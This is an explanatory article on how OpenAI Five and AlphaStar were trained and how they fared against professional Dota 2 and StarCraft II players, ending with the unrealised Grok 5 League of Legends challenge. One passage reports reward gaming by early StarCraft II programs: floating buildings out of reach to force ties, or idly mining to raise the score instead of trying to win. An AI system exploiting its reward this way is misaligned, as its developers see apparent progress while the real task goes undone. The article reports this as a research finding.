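# AI victories over professional players in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and what they show about general capability

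## What are Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and why did AI researchers choose them?

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are competitive video games in which two sides fight over a map in real time, and neither side can see everything the other is doing. Both have professional players and large tournaments. Between 2017 and 2019, the AI laboratories OpenAI and Google's DeepMind built programs that learned the games and beat professionals. OpenAI called its team of Dota 2 programs OpenAI Five, and DeepMind called its StarCraft II program AlphaStar.

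### How the games work

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010. Competitive games are usually one against one. Each player picks one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, on buildings that produce an army, and on research that unlocks stronger units. Every purchase involves a trade-off, because a new worker brings in more minerals later but a soldier bought with the same minerals might save a battle now. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*).

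Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a single character, a "hero", chosen from more than a hundred before the game starts. The teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the "ancient", a large structure in the other team's base. Towers guard the three paths between the bases, and weak computer-controlled soldiers called "creeps" constantly march along them. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes and destroying buildings. They grow more powerful by buying items with the gold and by gaining experience. A hero who dies returns after a delay. Games last about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on its system.

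OpenAI (2018) described Dota 2 as a real-time strategy game, though many players would call it a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) defines real-time strategy games as ones in which players build an economy and an army, and a Dota 2 player builds no base and trains no troops. Dota 2 does, however, descend from a fan-made modification of Warcraft III, a real-time strategy game, and kept its controls. Berner and colleagues also call Dota 2 a real-time strategy game, but in a footnote they contrast it with "RTS games like Starcraft". They write that the measure of dexterity in Dota 2 is reaction time, while in StarCraft it is the number of actions a player can make in a minute, because so many units need orders. The two games therefore test rather different things, cooperation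 among five characters in Dota 2 and a single player's management of an economy and an army in StarCraft.

### Fine control and large-scale planning

StarCraft players divide the game's skills into "micro" and "macro". Micro is the control of individual units, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of a fight. Macro is production and growth, which includes deciding what to build, when to add a second base, and how to keep new units coming. According to Ontañón and colleagues, a good micro player keeps units alive for longer, and a good macro player usually has the larger army.

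Their own survey uses a finer scale, with a rough time for each level. Strategy changes over about three minutes, tactics over about thirty seconds, and reactive control, the moving and aiming of single units, over about one second. For example, a player's strategy from the start might be to "rush", which means building a small army quickly and attacking before the opponent is ready. Surrounding the enemy on arrival is tactics, and steering each soldier out of the line of fire is reactive control. Dota 2 has a similar division between fine control, such as landing the killing blow on a creep, and planning, such as giving up one side of the map to take the other.

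Computers have an obvious advantage over people in fine control but not in planning. A program could win battles through speed and precision that no human hand can match, and such a win would be weak evidence that it plans well. StarCraft II has a programming interface that lists every visible unit at once and accepts orders unit by unit, with no camera to move. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues wrote that comparing a program with humans through this interface would count as "cheating", because it gives the program significant extra information.

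A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute, or APM. Vinyals and colleagues report that humans typically manage between 30 and 300 APM, that the figure rises roughly with skill, and that professionals often spike above 500. Both games measure skill with a matchmaking rating, or MMR, a score similar to a chess rating that helps the game find evenly matched opponents. StarCraft II sorts its players by MMR into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. Dota 2 uses its own scale. According to figures OpenAI gave in 2018, a rating of 2,500 was at the 46th percentile of players and 5,500 was at the 99th.

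### What made the games hard for AI

Computers had already beaten world champions at chess, in 1997, and at Go, in 2016. The table compares those two games with Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The numbers for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues. Those for StarCraft II come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 paper on AlphaStar by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues.

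| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 | thousands |
| Options at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 10²⁶ |
| What a player can see | whole board | whole board | area near own team | area near own units |

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a 45-minute game has 81,000 frames. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which gives the figure of about 20,000 decisions. Most of them were minor, such as ordering a hero to walk somewhere, whereas OpenAI acknowledged that almost every move in chess and Go is strategic.

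The number of options depends even more on the method of counting. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues counted about 10⁸ for StarCraft II, using an interface that imitated a human pointing and clicking. AlphaStar's interface gives 10²⁶, because a single action could name any subset of the player's units, a target and the time of the next action. For the original StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues estimated between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰, assuming that each of 50 to 200 units could separately receive one of about ten orders. Many of these options are also nearly equivalent, such as two clicks very close together, so the ratio of 10²⁶ to 250 doesn't measure relative difficulty.

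Both games are too large for the method behind the classic chess programs, which search through possible moves and replies. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that such a search could not work in real-time strategy games without some simplification. They calculated that 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares can be arranged in about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ ways, compared with an estimated 10¹⁷⁰ positions in Go.

Hidden information is another difficulty. Players see only the ground near their own units and buildings, and a "fog of war" covers the rest. Researchers call this partial observability. A StarCraft player who suspects an attack has to scout, which means sending a unit to look, and guess what happens between visits. The screen also shows only part of the map at a time. In the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected in 2017, moving the camera was the most frequent action, at 43 per cent of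 the total.

Actions also have delayed effects. An early choice of building may decide a battle many minutes later, and a program that is told only who won has to work out which of its thousands of actions mattered, a problem known as credit assignment.

Finally, StarCraft has no single best strategy. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the system, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors. An early rush can beat a player who has spent everything on workers. A player who invests in defences can survive the rush and come out ahead, but may then fall behind a player who spent everything on workers. A program that keeps learning to beat its latest opponent may therefore cycle through the same strategies forever without improving, and a program that beats one strong opponent may still lose to a weaker one with the right strategy.

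### How a program learns to play

A *policy* is the function a program uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In both systems, the policy was a neural network. OpenAI Five's policy received the health, position and other details of everything its team could see, and assigned a probability to each possible action, such as a movement or an attack. A policy is written π(a | o), the probability of action a given the observations o.

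A *reward* is a number that the program receives for what happens in the game. The plainest one for StarCraft II is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error to obtain more reward. The quantity to maximise at time t is usually the sum of all future rewards,

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less than near ones.

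In an early StarCraft II experiment, what the programs learned depended heavily on the reward. Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs in 2017 against the easiest of the game's built-in computer opponents, with 100 runs for each design and 600 million steps in each run. None of the programs learned to win a single game. Among those rewarded only for the result, the most successful played as the Terran race, whose buildings can fly, and kept its buildings out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Other programs were rewarded with the game's running score, which counts resources, units and buildings. Most of these left their first workers mining and built nothing more, which collected points safely but had almost nothing to do with winning.

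In *self-play*, a program plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five learned this way, starting from random play. OpenAI reported that in the first games the heroes walked aimlessly around the map, and that after several hours of training they were collecting gold from creeps and fighting over the middle path.

In *imitation learning*, a network learns from recorded human games by adjusting its parameters to predict what the player did next at a given moment. Vinyals and colleagues had 800,000 recorded StarCraft II games for this purpose in 2017, and AlphaStar later trained by imitation before moving on to reinforcement learning.

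### StarCraft programs before 2019

Researchers had been entering programs, or "bots", in annual StarCraft competitions since 2010, mostly using the original 1998 game. A typical bot split the game into separate problems such as strategy, tactics and scouting. Programmers often wrote the strategies in advance and left the bot to choose among them.

The bots were weak by human standards. In 2013, Ontañón and colleagues found that the best ones ranked between D and D+ on iCCup, an online ladder with grades from E up to A+ and then "Olympic". Average amateurs ranked between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that even amateurs could still beat the best bots. StarCraft II's built-in AI, a set of scripted opponents with ten difficulty levels, was also a weak test. Its fixed rules make it easy to exploit, and its top three levels cheat by taking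 extra resources or seeing through the fog.

Most of these bots sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute, according to DeepMind, many times the rate of any professional. They still lost to amateurs, which is good evidence that speed alone does not win at StarCraft, at least when the planning behind it is weak enough.

The learning programs of 2017 had a similar imbalance. Vinyals and colleagues tested them on small exercises taken from the full game and compared them with two people, a novice-level tester at DeepMind and a Grandmaster. In an exercise with only fighting, the best program averaged 101 points, against 41 for the tester and 215 for the Grandmaster. In another, the player had to build workers, supply depots and barracks in the right order before producing soldiers. The three trained programs each averaged 6 points or fewer, while the tester scored 138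 and the Grandmaster 133. Two people are a small sample, but such a large gap in a task of a few steps shows that the programs were far from being able to plan a whole game.

In January 2019 DeepMind said that the best earlier systems had relied on hand-written components, restricted rules, simplified maps or superhuman abilities, and that even with this help none had come close to professionals. DeepMind had a new system to promote, but the 2013 ladder grades from university researchers support its assessment.

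### Why the laboratories chose them

Some of the reasons were practical. Vinyals and colleagues pointed out that games have a clear measure of success and that popular ones have many skilled players to compare an AI with. Games are also designed outside the laboratory, so researchers cannot adjust the problem to suit their methods. Researchers can also run many copies of a game at high speed. StarCraft II ran more than ten times faster than real time on one processor thread.

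Researchers chose these games mainly because they thought they resembled problems outside games. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that complex video games begin to capture the "messiness and continuous nature of the real world", and it hoped that systems able to master them would be "highly general". It added that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its application to real-world tasks. At DeepMind, Vinyals and colleagues named personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as fields that also require real-time decisions based on incomplete information. DeepMind also mentioned weather prediction and language understanding. Professionals had always found it easy to beat StarCraft bots by provoking them into mistakes, and DeepMind hoped that a training method that removed such weaknesses might help make AI safer and more reliable in areas such as energy.

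In 2013, before either project began, Ontañón and colleagues compared real-time strategy games to road traffic, finance and weather forecasting, though they noted that the games are smaller, finite worlds with simpler dynamics. The practical reasons for choosing the games also make them less like these real problems. A city's traffic has no agreed score, and nobody can replay it thousands of times at high speed. Berner and colleagues included this limit when they hypothesised in 2019 that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that it "can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances".

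## Which professionals did AI systems beat, and which beat them?

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, and AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals in December 2018. Each also lost to professionals in public. The table lists the main results in chronological order, with the most important limit on each contest.

| Date | System | Opponent | Format | Result | Main restriction |
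|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | OpenAI's one-on-one bot | Dendi | one against one, live | won | one hero on each side |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five | former professionals and casters | five against five, exhibition | won 2–1 | reduced choice of heroes |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese all-stars | one game against each, live | lost both | 18 heroes |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar, early version | TLO | five games, private | won 5–0 | one race, one map |
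| December 2018 | AlphaStar, early version | MaNa | five games, private | won 5–0 | one race, one map |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar, camera prototype | MaNa | one game, live | lost | AlphaStar had to move a camera |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG | best of three, live | won 2–0 | 17 heroes |
| July and August 2019 | AlphaStar, final version | players on the European ladder | 30 games with each race | ratings of 5,835 to 6,275 | four maps |

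### Dota 2, from one player to five

OpenAI's first public win came in August 2017 at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, where its bot beat Dendi, a well-known Ukrainian professional, live on stage. They played one against one, which leaves out the teamwork that makes up much of normal Dota 2. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said afterwards that the bot had learned by playing against itself for two weeks.

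By June 2018 OpenAI Five, a full team of five AI players, was beating amateur and semi-professional teams. In early August it won an exhibition against a strong team of former professionals and match commentators, though not an active professional team. Later that month it lost at The International 2018 to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, and then to an all-star team of retired Chinese professionals.

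OpenAI kept training the system for another eight months. On 13 April 2019, in San Francisco, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the winners of The International 2018, and won 2–0. In its announcement two days later, OpenAI (2019) called this the first time an AI had beaten the world champions in an esports game.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both beaten good professionals privately but had "lost their live pro matches", and that the OG match was therefore the first AI win over esports professionals on a livestream. OpenAI was right about the earlier losses, but its claim to be first holds only for the full team game, because its own bot had beaten Dendi in front of an audience twenty months before.

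Two games are also a small sample. If OpenAI Five and OG had been evenly matched, OpenAI Five would still have won both games a quarter of the time. The match shows that OpenAI Five could beat the best team in the world under the agreed rules, but not how often it would.

Other evidence also suggests that the system had improved a great deal since its losses. According to OpenAI, the version that faced OG won 99.9 per cent of its games against the version from The International 2018. OpenAI notes that this figure favours the newer version, because the games were played on the current edition of Dota 2 and the older version had trained on an earlier one. Still, that bias would have to be enormous to explain such a lopsided result. The system also won 99.4 per cent of 42,729 games against the public later that April, though few of those opponents were professionals.

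OpenAI also used the event to show mixed teams of humans and AI. The casters Sheever and Blitz played on one side and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other, with OpenAI Five filling the remaining places. OpenAI had trained the system only with copies of itself as teammates, and wrote that it was very surprised by how well the mixed teams worked. It had considered a similar match for The International 2018 but had assumed the system would need special training first.

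### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind's AlphaStar played its first matches against professionals in private in December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for ten wins in a row, since a player facing equal opponents would manage that about once in a thousand attempts. The conditions, however, helped AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that this early version played with and against only one race, on only one map. It did not have to move a camera, and it faced looser limits on its speed than later versions. The win over MaNa is a much stronger result than the win over TLO, who was playing a race he did not use as a professional.

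DeepMind then built a prototype that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a single live game in January 2019. One game is weak evidence of which was stronger, as are the two games against OG. When OpenAI Five played its match in April, AlphaStar had played one game against a professional in public and lost it.

### The 2019 ladder test

For its next test, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system, rather than inviting named professionals to a match. It estimated AlphaStar's strength from games against whichever opponents the system chose. This allowed DeepMind to test AlphaStar as and against all three races in the normal competitive game.

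AlphaStar played under anonymous account names and without information about its opponents' identities. It faced only players who had opted in to the experiment, as most players on the server had. Many of its opponents did not realise they were playing a program. The games used four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed its set of seven maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind chose to use the four that remained from the old set instead of retraining AlphaStar. This restriction was fairly mild, since human players may also narrow their choice to four maps.

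DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training:

| Version | Games with each race | Rating | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (imitation of human games only) | 30 | average of 3,699 | above 84% |
| Mid (after 27 days of league training) | 60 | not given as one figure | top 0.5% |
| Final (after 44 days of league training) | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | above 99.8% |

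The first two versions started with new accounts, and Battle.net updated their ratings in the usual way. The middle version's accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped its test while its rating was still rising. DeepMind spread the final version's games over several accounts, which saved time and made the program harder to identify. These accounts started at ratings near those of the middle version.

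Battle.net's running total no longer gave a single rating for a program spread over several accounts, so DeepMind calculated one from the results. It used the model behind Blizzard's own ratings. If AlphaStar's rating is r and its opponent's is r_i, then

probability that AlphaStar wins = Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the two ratings are equal, x is 0 and each side has a 50 per cent chance. One way to understand the formula is to imagine that each player's form varies from game to game around a fixed rating, with a standard deviation of 400 points, and that whoever is in better form on the day wins. The gap between two such players varies by 400 × √2, or about 566 points. Blizzard's model also allows for a little uncertainty in each rating, which raises the number to 568.

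A player rated 500 points above AlphaStar should win about 81 per cent of their games against it, because 500/568 is 0.88 and Φ(0.88) is about 0.81.

DeepMind worked backwards from the results and the opponents' ratings to find the rating r that made those results most probable. A win against a player rated 6,000 raises the estimate, and a loss to one rated 5,500 lowers it sharply. To check the method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, compared with the average of 6,336 that Battle.net reported for him. They also found that AlphaStar's win rates against opponents at different ratings closely followed the model, as human win rates do.

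The method was sound, but 30 games leave a wide margin of error. By the same formula, 30 games against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 130 points, so a rating of 6,275 is consistent with a true strength of roughly 6,000 to 6,550. The calculation also treats every game as independent. That was reasonable because the opponents were strangers who met an anonymous account once, but it would not be if they could study the program and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play.

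### Was AlphaStar superhuman?

All three ratings placed AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top league. DeepMind compared it with about 90,000 players on the European server who had been active enough to hold a rank. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of them, which leaves about 180 players rated at least as high. This was a large advance for a program, since the best StarCraft bots had been losing to amateurs two years earlier.

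TLO, one of them, had a rating of 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's with any race. If the formula holds, he should have won about 54 per cent of games against its Protoss, 69 per cent against its Terran and 81 per cent against its Zerg. After 30 games, his lead over its Zerg rating is large enough to be meaningful, but his lead over its Protoss rating is far too small.

On these figures, a player with TLO's rating would lose 5–0 to the ladder version of AlphaStar's Protoss only about one time in fifty. His actual 5–0 loss in the private matches was probably due in large part to his playing an unfamiliar race and to the looser limits on the early version. DeepMind properly tested only the ladder version.

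Researchers disagreed about what to call AlphaStar's level of play. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, described it as "superhuman" and said he had not expected to see it for another couple of years. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs a tournament for StarCraft bots, said AlphaStar was not yet close to the level of a world champion. AlphaStar's ladder results support Churchill, since they put it among strong professionals. "Superhuman" normally means better than every human, as the best chess programs are. Vinyals and colleagues claimed only Grandmaster level.

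OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 champions, in April 2019. They played only two games, in a version limited to 17 of the game's more than one hundred heroes. OpenAI retired the system from competition immediately after its public games that month, so nobody found out how it would have done in a long series against OG, or against other leading teams that had prepared for it.

### Grok 5 and the challenge to T1

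OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each learned a single game. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match for a general-purpose model, writing on X that Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, would play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-against-five game of the same type as Dota 2.

Musk attached conditions that neither of the earlier systems had faced. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera, with normal human vision, and would have to learn partly by reading about it. It could not react or click faster than an average human. A later article, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, gives the limit as a professional player's speed. Professional speed would let Grok start level with its opponents, whereas average speed would put it at a disadvantage and it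 would need better judgement to win.

T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third straight world championship, accepted at once. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, also offered to discuss it with Musk. In December 2025 T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said at a news conference in Seoul that he believed his team could win.

The teams had still not set a date in April 2026. That month Faker appeared on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Lee warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without limits on Grok, because computers don't have humans' reaction delay. Faker replied that the two sides would agree on a limit, as NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reported. He said that a program that could dodge every attack instantly would make the contest pointless,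 and that the match should depend on judgement and positioning.

xAI does seem to have worked on the problem. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* relays a Business Insider investigation in which three sources described at least five "war rooms" at the company, groups of staff moved onto an urgent problem for months at a time. One of them was for teaching Grok to play League of Legends. The company has not published any results from this work against professional players.

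As of 25 November 2026, a year after the challenge, there was no report that the match had taken place and no announced date. Grok 5 had not been released. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 5 should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That would be January or February 2027, so a match in 2026 is very unlikely.

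T1 is no longer the obvious opponent either. On 9 November it lost to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming in the semi-final of the 2026 world championship (Znews, *T1 kết thúc 3 năm thống trị Liên Minh Huyền Thoại*, 2026). Its next exhibition is on 5 December in Barcelona, and NOWnews' *LOL／Zeus重返T1首場比賽！12/5出征紅牛杯 對決歐洲3大強豪戰隊* (2026) lists three human teams from Europe as the other participants.

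## How was OpenAI Five trained to play Dota 2?

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 by having it play against itself. As the neural network played, an algorithm adjusted it to make actions with good results more likely. Most of the methods existed before the project, and Berner and colleagues credit the result mainly to the scale on which OpenAI used them.

### From observation to action

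At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, instead of an image of the screen. Most of the numbers described up to 189 units and buildings, including each one's position, the direction it was facing and its health over the last 16 steps. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the program kept receiving the details from the last time the hero was visible. OpenAI left out the screen images because it wanted to study strategy instead of vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power.

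The network's first layers condensed these numbers into a single list and passed it to a "long short-term memory", or LSTM. An LSTM is a type of network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them as new observations arrive. This memory lets the choice of action depend on earlier events in the game as well as on the current moment. OpenAI Five's LSTM had 4,096 units and contained 84 per cent of the network's roughly 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

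The network had two main outputs: the policy's probabilities for each action, and a "value", which estimated how much reward was still to come.

Five copies of the network each controlled one hero. They had identical parameters but separate memories, and each received an extra input identifying its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share vision, so the copies received almost the same observations. The network also pooled part of this information across the five copies before it reached the LSTMs, so the copies could share details of what they observed but not the contents of their memories.

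OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. It first picked a basic action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. In the games against OG, a hero had about eight of these available on average. Depending on the action, the network then picked one of 189 units as a target or a point on a nine-by-nine grid. OpenAI wrote simple scripts to handle a few other jobs, including buying items.

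OpenAI also used the network to choose heroes before the game, by adding a small output that estimated the probability of winning. With 17 heroes allowed, there were only 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could calculate the estimate for every pair in advance. A separate program then picked the hero that gave the team the best estimated chance of winning against the opponent's strongest replies.

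### The reward

The aim was to win, but a reward for winning alone would come once in about 20,000 steps. OpenAI therefore used a "shaped" reward, which also gave points for things that players generally consider good. These are some examples from the paper's full list:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 | every hero on the team |
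| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | that hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | that hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 | that hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |

A kill still earns a net reward despite its −0.6 penalty, because it also brings gold and experience, which earn a large reward of their own.

OpenAI made three adjustments to these figures. First, it subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. Otherwise, two copies of the system could both have scored well by gathering gold without fighting. Second, it multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so after half an hour a unit of gold was worth about a fifth as much as at the start. Without this adjustment, the training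 would have concentrated on the final stages of the game, because heroes become far more powerful then and earn more rewards.

The last adjustment, "team spirit", set how far heroes shared their rewards:

final reward = (1 − τ) × hero's own reward + τ × team's average reward

When τ is 0, each hero keeps everything it earns, and when τ is 1, the team splits everything equally. If τ is 0.3 and one hero earns 3 points while its teammates earn nothing, the team's average is 0.6, so the hero receives 2.28 points and each teammate receives 0.18. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In tests, Berner and colleagues found that heroes that kept all their reward learned fastest at the very beginning, probably because each got a clearer signal about its own actions. Heroes that shared some of their reward soon overtook them.

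OpenAI measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a program acting at random scored 0. A lead of about 8.3 points meant winning roughly 80 per cent of games. A simple scripted bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254.

In a small experiment, OpenAI rewarded the program only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, well above the scripted bot, which Berner and colleagues call surprising. The shaped reward was not essential for learning to play, but the experiment was too small to show whether a program could have reached professional level without it.

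OpenAI Five did not imitate human games, but members of the team used their own knowledge of Dota 2 to choose its rewards. The shaped reward is therefore also a reason to be cautious about saying that it taught itself everything.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI adjusted the network with *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). OpenAI had considered several alternatives for Dota 2, and PPO was the first to show any progress. It has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

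PPO first needs to know whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. It can compare the network's value estimates before and after the action:

δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV_{t+1} − V_t

Here V_t is the network's estimate of future reward at step t, r_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the first estimate is 2 points, the hero then gains 0.3, and the new estimate is 2.1, the step went about 0.4 points better than estimated.

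The *advantage* of an action, A_t, adds up these surprises over the following steps, with less weight on later ones:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so a surprise 20 steps later (less than three seconds of play) counted only about a third as much as an immediate one. If a good decision's benefit came five minutes later, training could reward the decision only if the value estimate rose soon after it. Learning long-term strategy therefore depended heavily on accurate value estimates.

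The simplest way to use the advantages would be to make every good action as probable as possible. This can easily ruin a policy, because the data come from the old policy and say little about how a very different one would perform. PPO deals with the problem by limiting the benefit of any change. Let ρ_t be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then adjusts the network to increase the average of

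min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε counts as the nearest end of the range. OpenAI used ε = 0.2.

For example, suppose the old policy attacked a tower with a probability of 10 per cent. If the attack turned out well, raising the probability to 12 per cent improves the score, but raising it further brings no extra benefit. If the attack turned out badly, lowering the probability improves the score only down to 8 per cent. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them. The "min" keeps the full penalty for changes in the wrong direction, such as making a bad attack more likely.

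Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the best result as 1. With ε set to 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, worse than random behaviour.

The full algorithm also trains the value estimate. It adds a small bonus for unpredictability so that the policy doesn't settle on one way of playing too early. OpenAI reduced this bonus to a tenth of its original size as training went on.

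### The training loop

An earlier version of OpenAI Five, in June 2018, trained on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and 128,000 processor cores, according to OpenAI. The later system was larger and split the work among several groups of machines:

1. Between 80,000 and 172,800 ordinary processors ran the games. They ran them at about half normal speed, because this let OpenAI run slightly more than twice as many at once.
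2. A group of 500 to 1,440 GPUs ran the network and chose the actions.
3. After every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent their data to a third group, of 480 to 1,536 GPUs, which calculated the changes to the network.
4. After every 32 changes, this third group published a new version of the network, and the machines choosing the actions switched to it, often in the middle of a game.

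Each GPU in the third group processed 120 samples of 16 time steps at a time. At the peak of 1,536 GPUs, each update to the network used a batch of 120 × 16 × 1,536 = 2,949,120 time steps. That is about 109 hours of Dota 2, with all five heroes' decisions at every step.

The newest version played against itself in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent. Playing older versions helped to stop it from forgetting how to beat other styles of play. OpenAI added the newest version to a pool of past opponents at regular intervals. Whenever the newest version beat one of these opponents, that opponent became less likely to appear again, so that training time went to those that were still hard to beat.

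Self-play still left some strategies unexplored, such as killing Roshan, a powerful monster that gives teams a valuable prize. Roshan easily defeated the heroes early in training, so by the time they were strong enough to win, the policy had learned never to approach it. To fix this, OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

The five heroes also tended to move down one path together, which won fights but gave up the resources elsewhere. OpenAI assigned them to particular paths and penalised them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later found that training went about as well without this rule.

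### Batch size and fresh data

OpenAI ran a set of smaller experiments to find out which parts of this loop mattered. Each covered roughly the first week of training.

In one experiment, OpenAI changed the batch size, adding machines in proportion. A batch of 983,040 steps required eight times the hardware of a batch of 122,880 and reached a given level of skill about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as much computing in total. Larger batches helped more as the program improved, and Berner and colleagues suspect that the trade-off gets better later in training, though they did not test this. They also did not retune the other settings for each batch size.

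The age of the training data mattered more than OpenAI had expected. At the start of the project, machines sent in their data only after finishing a whole game, so some of it was hours old and came from a network that had since changed thousands of times. Adjustments based on this old data were often useless or harmful. In a controlled test, a delay of about eight versions slowed learning significantly, even though it amounted to only a few minutes. OpenAI designed the final system to keep its data within about one version of the current network.

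Reusing data also slowed learning, which took about twice as long when the system used each sample two or three times on average. When OpenAI cut the number of game machines to an eighth, the system used each sample about six times and stalled below a TrueSkill of 75, worse than the scripted bot. Fewer machines also meant fewer different games to learn from, so reuse may not be the only cause of that result. OpenAI ran most settings only once, but four identical runs differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points, so chance is unlikely to explain effects this large.

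These results show that OpenAI Five could learn very little from any one game and needed a constant supply of new ones.

### Surgery and Rerun

During the ten months, Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI gave the network more information and more control. Such changes would normally require training a new network from scratch. OpenAI instead developed a set of techniques it called "surgery", which transferred a trained network to the new conditions while preserving its skill. More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and a number of others failed.

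The simplest kind added new information, such as the time until certain creeps would next appear. Suppose that a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. Surgery adds new columns to W for the new inputs and fills them with zeros:

[W 0] × [x, x_new] = Wx + 0 × x_new = Wx

The output is the same as before, so the network plays just as well. Training can then change the zeros if the new information is useful.

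Other changes had no exact solution. In August 2018, OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 units to 4,096, which increased the whole network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. If the new weights had started at zero, all the new units would have stayed identical, and large random weights would have made the network play worse. OpenAI therefore used the largest random weights that caused no noticeable loss of skill.

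OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. "Buyback" lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, and a script originally decided when to use it. When OpenAI gave the network this decision all at once, the network used buyback badly. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI therefore introduced such changes in a few games at first and slowly extended them to all.

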